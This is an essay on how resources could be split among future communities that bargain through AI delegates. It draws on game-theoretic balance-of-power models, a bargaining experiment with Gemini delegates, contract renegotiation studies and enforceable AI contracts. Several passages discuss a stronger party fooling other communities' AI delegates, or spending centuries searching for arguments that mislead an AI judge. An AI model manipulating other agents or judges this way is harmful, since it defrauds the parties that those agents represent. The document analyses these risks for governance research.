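Staying below that limit can mean giving up good deals. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* gives the example of land redistribution that would raise total production but take away the owners' power to insist on compensation, so the owners would block it. Suppose A has 45 units, B has 30 and D has 25, and A could get twice as much out of ten of B's units as B does. After the transfer, A would have 65 units out of 110 and could refuse to pay B, so B does better to keep the ten units and use them less productively.

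### Why a leader might stop at half

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1986) models states that attack each other and absorb their victims' resources. Such systems can be stable with any number of states from two to five, and three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense. The most stable peaceful distributions of resources are unequal.

The political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed a related idea in *A Theory of the Balance of Power*. In an example with three communities, A has 40 units, B has 35 and D has 25. A and B plan to attack D and take everything it has. D can save itself by immediately giving A ten units, which leaves A with 50, exactly half the total, and D with 15. B will no longer help A attack D, because any further gain would put A above half, and A could then take everything from B. B has to help defend D, and together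 they are just strong enough to hold A off.

Wagner adds that this works only if B cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If B has time to make a counter-offer, B and D will both prefer to join forces against A. D survives either way, but it loses 40% of its holdings if the transfer goes through. Two AI delegates could probably finish such a transfer before a third had heard of it, which would favour the leader.

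Unbreakable contracts could make D's position worse. According to Wagner, better ways of making binding agreements may make the system less stable, because a victim is protected partly by its attackers' inability to trust each other to divide it fairly. B won't join an attack on D if it fears that A will take more than its share and pass the halfway mark. But if A and B can sign an unbreakable contract to end with 50 units each, B can join safely, and D is eliminated.

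### Which divisions last when the strong can take from the weak

Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, studies an even harsher world, in which any group can take resources from any less powerful group with certainty and without loss. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, state the rule that one division of resources beats another if the parties who would gain from the change have more power than those who would lose, counting what each has before the change. Parties whose holdings would stay the same don't fight. In the simplest version, a group's power is the sum of its members' holdings.

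Equal thirds can't last under these rules, because any two communities can take everything from the third and end with half each. Jordan uses a *stable set* to find out which divisions can last. No division in the set beats another in it, and every division outside the set loses to at least one inside. With three communities and a total of 100 units, the stable set contains three kinds of division.

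| Division | What prevents a change |
|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | Nobody else has any power |
| 50, 50, 0 | Neither owner outweighs the other |
| 50, 25, 25 | The two smaller communities defend each other |

The last kind persists only if communities look ahead. If D stayed neutral, A could take B's 25 units, but A would then have 75 and could take D's as well. D foresees this and joins B, which makes the two sides equal. Rowat and Kerber note that Jordan proved a general link between stable sets and what farsighted players would accept, given consistent expectations about what happens next.

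The two smaller communities also have to be equal. If they aren't, the second strongest may be the greatest danger to the weakest. In the earlier example, D gave up ten units and the division became 50, 35 and 15. Under Jordan's rules that wouldn't save D, because B could take D's 15 units and draw level with A, and A would lose nothing by letting it happen.

A different rule about force would protect D. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) analyses a game in which only a coalition with more than half of all wealth can take anything. Under this rule, B can't rob D without A's help, and the stable set includes any division in which one community has exactly half the wealth. It also includes an equal division among two, four, eight or any other power of two communities, but not an equal division among three.

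These models leave out the losses from fighting and any advantage defenders have. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, as MacAskill thinks they may be, a leader with 60% could not take what the others already held. The others could not take anything back from the leader either, so they would have to rely on refusing new deals.

### Allies who would be next

An alliance against the leader can be dangerous for its weaker members. Suppose A has 40 units, B has 35 and D has 25, fighting uses up no resources, and the larger side always wins. B and D can defeat A together. But if they divide A's holdings in proportion to what each brought, B ends with about 58 units and D with about 42. B can then take everything from D. D would be safe only if the two ended with 50 units each, which would require D to get 25 of the 40 captured units despite being the weaker partner. If B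 ended with even 52 units, D would lose everything, so D may do better to leave A in the lead.

Combining against the leader can be safer when there are more rivals. Suppose A has 45 units and three others have 20, 18 and 17. Together the three outweigh A by 55 to 45. If they defeat A and share its holdings in proportion to their own, they have about 36, 33 and 31. Any two could then remove the third, but the stronger of the two could next remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. It would also be a mistake for any of the three to join A instead, since A outweighs any two of them combined. A leader facing three moderately weak rivals may therefore be in more danger than one facing two stronger ones.

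### How long the others have

Suppose A, B and D each start with a third, and every surplus is split in proportion to holdings but with the 52/48 tilt in A's favour. A reaches half of the total after that total has doubled about 12 times, when the communities are about 5,400 times richer than at the start. If five communities start with equal shares, A needs about 25 doublings to reach half, and with ten it needs about 39.

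At 2% growth a year, 12 doublings take more than 400 years. If AI-run industry doubles everyone's holdings every month, the same 12 doublings take about a year. A 54/46 tilt would cut the number of doublings needed to about six. If only a fifth of growth came from bargains, it would take 62.

During that time, A's share rises by only about 1.3 percentage points per doubling, or about one point per generation at 2% growth, so the other communities have no obvious moment to act. They may also reasonably doubt that the trend will continue. As with Fearon's declining states, each step may seem too small to fight over.

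The communities could deal with this by agreeing in advance to stop making new deals with anyone who passes 40%. A would reach that level after about five doublings, which leaves the others about seven more doublings before A has half. They would need a reliable way to measure holdings, and A would have a strong reason to hide some of its own.

### How A could break up the coalition

Each of the other communities would prefer to leave stopping A to the rest. Suppose A has 45% and nine communities share the remainder equally, about 6% each. Any eight of them together outweigh A. If eight are already refusing A's deals, the ninth can keep trading with A and still be protected, but if all nine reason this way, none of them will refuse.

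Once A has 49%, the other nine can outweigh it only if they all join together. None of them can rely on the others to do so, and A needs to win over only one. A could offer one community double what that community now holds, or about 11% of everything, and expect to end up with nearly all of the remaining 89%. Accepting could be the community's best choice if an unbreakable contract guaranteed its share. Otherwise it should refuse, because A would soon be strong enough to take the share back.

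A could win over a community with satiable values by offering it much less than a community with linear values would want. If one secure galaxy is enough for it, A can offer one of the roughly 20 billion within reach. Communities with linear values may then find that few others care enough to help them. A satiable community would still want good evidence that A would never take its galaxy.

A could also fool a delegate instead of paying. Suppose each of the nine delegates has an independent 4% chance of being fooled. If the coalition needs all nine, it has about a 31% chance of failing. If it can spare one member, A has to fool at least two, and the chance falls to about 5%. The coalition can spare a member only until A reaches 47%, so a coalition that acts a little earlier is much harder to break. But if the nine delegates are copies of the same model, one attack might work on all of them.

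### The cheapest partner

The most manipulable community can do best when alliances form, depending on what the alliance is for. Suppose any two of three communities can divide 100 new units between themselves and leave the third with nothing. A and B both insist on half, while the delegate of D, the most manipulable community, settles for 48. A and B take turns proposing, and each picks D as its partner because D accepts less. D gets 48 units every time. A and B each get 52 units half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 26.

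D does better than the others as long as it settles for more than a third. At 40 units, it gets more than their average of 30, but at 20 units it gets only half their average. A and B could also respond by lowering their demands, which would shrink D's advantage.

This holds only if D gets what the deal promises. A delegate that is easy to fool might trade 52 bright stars for 48 dim ones, or join an alliance to remove a rival without noticing that its partner would come out stronger. D's willingness to accept less can make it a popular partner for sharing new resources. But if A is looking for help to eliminate a competitor, it may invite D first and then attack D next.

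### AI agents in groups of three

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI help in three-party bargaining. They recruited 243 people, who played in 81 groups. Each player had coloured chips and privately knew how much each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided privately whether to accept. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade.

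Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an advisor, the model suggested moves. As a coach, it commented on moves the player had planned, and as a delegate, it acted for the player without asking. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved about 54% of the greatest possible joint gain. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62%, while the advisor and the coach made little difference. The improvement could be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help.

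People who never used the delegate to make an offer seemed to benefit from others' use of it. They gained 21.8% of the possible total on average, compared with 20.1% for those who used it and 17.9% for players in the earlier experiment. Zhu, Thain and colleagues think this is because the delegate proposed larger trades that gave more to the other side. On average, its offers were slightly less profitable for the person making them than offers made without it. These differences are also uncertain, but they suggest a more capable agent in a group doesn't always gain at its neighbours' expense.

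The experiment provides little evidence about whether B and D would combine against A. Every trade was between two people, so players could not form an alliance. All three had access to the same agent, and no player could build up power from one game to the next. A test of this would give one player a better agent, carry holdings over between rounds, and let the other two agree to refuse that player's offers.

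AI agents can at least do the kind of reasoning that alliances require. Zhu, Thain and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI agents reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. A player wins by controlling more than half of the supply centres, so the others often have to cooperate to stop whoever is ahead.

### How often states have stopped a leader

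The political scientist Kenneth Waltz claimed in 1993 that the dominance of one state leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate." Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked beyond modern Europe in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* and found no such general tendency. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), a blogger's summary of a companion book, says the book aims to disprove Waltz's claim, though the book accepts that balancing has played some role.

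*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva by a reviewer of four books on the subject, reached a similar conclusion. The evidence does not support the stronger versions of the theory, but there is a case for a weak version, in which states may try to balance without producing a balanced system.

Balancing failed against the state of Qin in ancient China. Its six main rivals tried several times to unite against it, but Qin broke up their alliances with separate deals and had conquered all six by 221 BC.

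Communities with AI delegates might do better than those six states, because they could monitor a leader's growth more closely and sign contracts that prevent any member from making a separate deal. But if they failed, the result could be harder to reverse. The Qin dynasty collapsed only 15 years after its victory. If AI systems could keep institutions stable for millions of years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, the other communities could not count on A's rule collapsing.

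## Would later renegotiation correct a lopsided agreement?

Even if the other communities can't stop A by force, they may still negotiate better terms later. Suppose a founding agreement left A with 80 units and B with 20, and the two can now produce 100 new units by cooperating. How much B recovers depends mostly on the *default*, which is what happens if the new talks fail.

### What happens if the talks fail

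If, without a deal, both sides would keep what they have and nobody would get the new units, the whole 100 is surplus. A 52/48 split leaves A with 132 units and B with 68, so B's share rises from 20% to 34%. As in the earlier fixed split, growth dilutes the old inequality, and another doubling on the same terms would bring B to 41%.

B does much worse if failed talks would lead to a fight over everything. With 80% of the resources, A might have an 80% chance of winning all 200 units. B could then expect 40 units from fighting, still 20% of the total, and would get little more by agreement.

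| If the talks fail | B's holdings, out of 200 | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep what they have, and nobody gets the new units | 68 | 34% |
| They fight over everything and destroy a tenth of it | 45.6 | 23% |
| They fight over everything and destroy nothing | 40 | 20% |
| The old agreement gives A 80% of the new units | 40 | 20% |
| A gets 90 of the new units without B's help, and B gets none | 24.8 | 12% |

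The default matters far more here than A's edge. If B's delegate were as good as A's, B's share in the first row would rise only from 34% to 35%.

Even in the first row, A gives up none of its original 80 units. If both communities have linear values and A's holdings are secure, A loses by returning any units, so it will refuse. When any change needs both sides' consent, either side can block one that would reduce its holdings. Renegotiation by consent can therefore divide new gains more equally, but it rarely corrects the original division.

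### Why agreements get reopened

People reopen contracts partly because they couldn't foresee everything when they signed. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) starts from the fact that it is often impractical to list every contingency. A treaty about starlight might not mention energy from black holes, and the communities would have to bargain over that energy once someone learned how to extract it.

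Moore and Hart ask whether the parties could fill such gaps by including a procedure for revising the terms. They find that the procedure has limited effect, because the parties can always cancel the contract and write another. A and B might try to prevent stubbornness by agreeing to destroy 30 of the new units if they miss a deadline. But once they had missed it, both would rather cancel that clause than lose 30 units, so the threat would put little pressure on either.

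The side that initially got worse terms can gain by renegotiating if the other side has since become dependent on it. Raymond Vernon proposed this in 1971 to explain disputes between multinational companies and their host countries, and the idea became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a company has the upper hand before it invests, because it can go elsewhere and may have skills that the country lacks. Once the company has built a mine, it can't take the mine away, so the government can demand higher taxes or seize the mine.

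Suppose A can spend 40 units to build a power plant in B's territory that will produce 100. If they agree on terms before A builds it, they split the surplus of 60 equally and each gains 30. If they bargain afterwards, A has already spent the 40 and B can block the plant, so they split the full 100. B then gains 50 and A gains only 10. If the plant cost more than 50, A would lose by building it, so it would refuse unless B could commit to terms in advance.

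The evidence for this kind of shift is strongest for natural resources. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda got no compensation. But Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, according to a study by Theodore Moran that Eden and colleagues describe.

*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no general shift of power to the host countries. Where technology kept changing, the companies' relative power could even grow. In Mexico, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and it lost leverage once the carmakers had strong ties with local firms. Eden and colleagues report that, across many case studies, companies usually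 protected their original terms.

A could do the same by keeping its industry out of B's territory and continuing to supply new technology that B needed. B would gain leverage only if A had to put something valuable within B's reach.

### Who gained when governments reopened contracts

Guasch's *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004) describes in more detail who benefits from renegotiation. It covers more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession gives a company the right to run infrastructure such as a road or water system, typically for 15 to 30 years.

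The parties renegotiated 30% of these contracts, or 41.5% excluding telecommunications. The figure was 54.7% in transport and 74.4% in water and sanitation. They did so an average of only 2.2 years after the government awarded the contract. Companies asked for 61% of the renegotiations, governments for 26%, and both together for 13%. The results mostly favoured the companies.

| Term | Changed in the company's favour | Changed against the company |
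|---|---|---|
| Timing of required investment | 69% | 18% |
| Prices charged to users | 62% | 19% |
| Annual fee paid to the government | 31% | 17% |

Vernon's model would predict the opposite, since the companies had their money sunk in pipes and roads. Guasch points out that the companies knew much more than the regulators, and that governments had few alternatives if an operator threatened to leave. In electricity, where other suppliers were often available, the parties renegotiated only 9.7% of contracts. Renegotiation was also much less common where a regulatory agency existed (17%) than where none did (61%).

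Some of these changes may have corrected deals that were bad for the company. Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of the contracts that companies had won in competitive bidding but only 8% of those negotiated directly with the government. Guasch attributes the difference to the good terms that companies got from the start in direct negotiation. A company that won by bidding too low might have needed better terms to survive.

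But a company could also bid low on purpose, expecting to improve the terms later. Guasch warns that an auction may then select the company most skilled at renegotiation instead of the most efficient one. Similarly, A could sign a founding agreement that was fair to B, then use its better delegate to gain more favorable terms whenever the agreement came up for revision.

### How long constitutions last

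Constitutions are more like founding agreements, because they set the rules for later decisions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) finds that only half of them last more than 19 years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), counts 792 new constitutions between 1789 and 2006, of which 518 had been replaced and another 82 formally suspended.

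Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, finds that constitutions last an average of 43 years in Western Europe and North America but only 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that a constitution's risk of being replaced peaks at about 15 years and then falls. If agreements between communities followed the same pattern, B's best chance of replacing a bad one would come fairly early.

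These figures don't show that replacement helps the weaker side. Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows, often during a war or another crisis. A community with 80% of all resources would be more like such a leader than like the leader's opponents.

New constitutions also tend to resemble the ones they replace, with a correlation of 0.53 across 92 features. And countries don't always replace constitutions that have bad origins. Chile kept the Pinochet dictatorship's constitution after returning to democracy, though with significant amendments.

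### Agreements that expire

B could insist that the founding agreement last only for a fixed term. In the Forethought paper on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests a first deal about resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

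A fixed term limits both the damage from a bad deal and the protection from a good one. Moorhouse notes that a party that has grown stronger by renewal will get better terms. In the example of two great powers, if A has a 90% chance of winning everything without a deal, splitting the surplus equally gives B about 30% of the total.

Suppose the first deal covers a tenth of all resources, and the two sides negotiate the other nine tenths later. The table gives B's final share.

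| B's share in the first deal | If that deal covers everything forever | If they renegotiate at even odds | If they renegotiate when A has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 20% | 47% | 29% |

B gains from a fixed term only if it can expect more at renewal than it got at first. The table also assumes that the first tenth doesn't affect who is stronger later. If that tenth included most of the Sun's output, losing it might leave B in a very weak position 20 years later, and the fixed term would have limited the damage much less than it seemed to.

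An approaching deadline could also start a race. Suppose 90 units remain to be divided, and either side can spend 5 units to strengthen its position. If only one side spends, its share rises from 50% to 60%, which is worth 9 units. If both spend, the split stays at 50% and each loses 5 units. Each side does better by spending, whether or not the other does, so both probably will. Moorhouse thinks the original deal might then break down before it expired.

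*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to reduce surprise. Special hardware could enforce a set of rules on AI chips for a fixed period, and even the user couldn't revoke the rules early. If everyone also committed to renewing well before the period ended, a party that didn't renew would give the others some warning. B would have more time to prepare, but A could still refuse to renew without better terms.

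### Cancelling a deal that was a mistake

Moorhouse also suggests a way to cancel deals that one side seriously misjudged, given what it could have known at the time. Courts already release people from some contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Moorhouse thinks a wiser society could apply a broader standard, and that AI could help judges apply it fairly. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether the deal was a mistake.

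The judge would have to tell a mistake from bad luck. If the unlikely moral theory in Moorhouse's example proved correct, Ben would lose everything and regret his deal with Ava, but the deal was reasonable when he made it.

B might find manipulation very hard to prove, because its delegate might have sensibly accepted 20% to get an early agreement. B could keep a copy of the delegate and repeat the talks many times without the suspect messages. If the copy usually got 45%, that would be evidence that those messages had lowered B's share. But the messages might have contained true and relevant information, and B might have no way to check whether they did.

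Even a good judge would make errors. Suppose manipulation affects 4% of agreements, and a judge who reviews every agreement recognises 80% of the manipulated ones but wrongly finds manipulation in 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 agreements, the judge would cancel 32 manipulated ones and 48 honest ones. A stricter standard of proof would save more of the honest agreements but also let more of the manipulated ones stand.

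The communities would have to bargain over the choice of judge too, and A could try to manipulate the judge as it had manipulated B's delegate. They could fix the choice in the original agreement. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties settle matters of judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family, by appointing an AI model with a fixed prompt and accepting its verdict as the truth. Neither side can then switch to a friendlier judge. But if the treaty lasted centuries, A would have that long to search for arguments that fooled the model. If the communities replaced it with newer models, they would have to agree on each one.

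Cotton-Barratt's proposal to settle only general principles now would give a judge even more power. In the comment on Moorhouse's summary, Cotton-Barratt argues that if people can build a system that can cancel bad deals, they might use it to work out the whole deal.

Even if the successors were wiser, they might disagree about what is fair, for example about whether to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution discussed earlier. If A had also become much stronger by then, B would have to rely on the benevolence of A's successors or on an enforcer that neither side controlled.

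### Promises that nobody can break

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a way to make AI agents keep their agreements. The agent works inside a closed software environment, and before each action it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. This works even against a malicious agent if the checking software is sound and the contract describes the outside world accurately.

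In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the agent can't prove that the hotel meets the contract's minimum rating. The agency can't collect its 300-euro fee until the trip is arranged, and the family can't withhold the fee after that.

A system that enforces agreements would protect B if A wanted to break a promise. It would also protect A if B had a good reason to demand a revision, because enforcement, as Ciliberto and colleagues put it, "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing." *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, since it can build trust but can also prevent recourse when the stakes are high.

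*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses two ways of enforcing contracts in a board game where language models may need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, software transfers the promised chips automatically, and a player who has run out scores zero whatever the reason. In the other, an AI judge reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers a particular move. The judge can interpret vague promises but cannot change terms that turned out to be unfair.

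Suppose the two great powers in the example agree on 5,000 units each, and A's chance of winning everything then rises from 50% to 99%. Without enforcement, A could demand new talks, and an equal division of the surplus would leave B with about 440 units. Perfect enforcement would let B keep its 5,000.

But if B's delegate had believed a lie about the odds and agreed to 6 units, enforcement would hold B to those 6. Without enforcement, B could repudiate the deal while the odds were still even, and would get 5,000 if new talks led to an equal division. With logarithmic values, being held to the bad deal is nearly three times as bad for B as losing the good one. Leaving aside the chance that B pulls ahead, B should want perfect enforcement only if it thinks A is at least three times as likely to break a fair agreement as B's own delegate is to sign a ruinous one.
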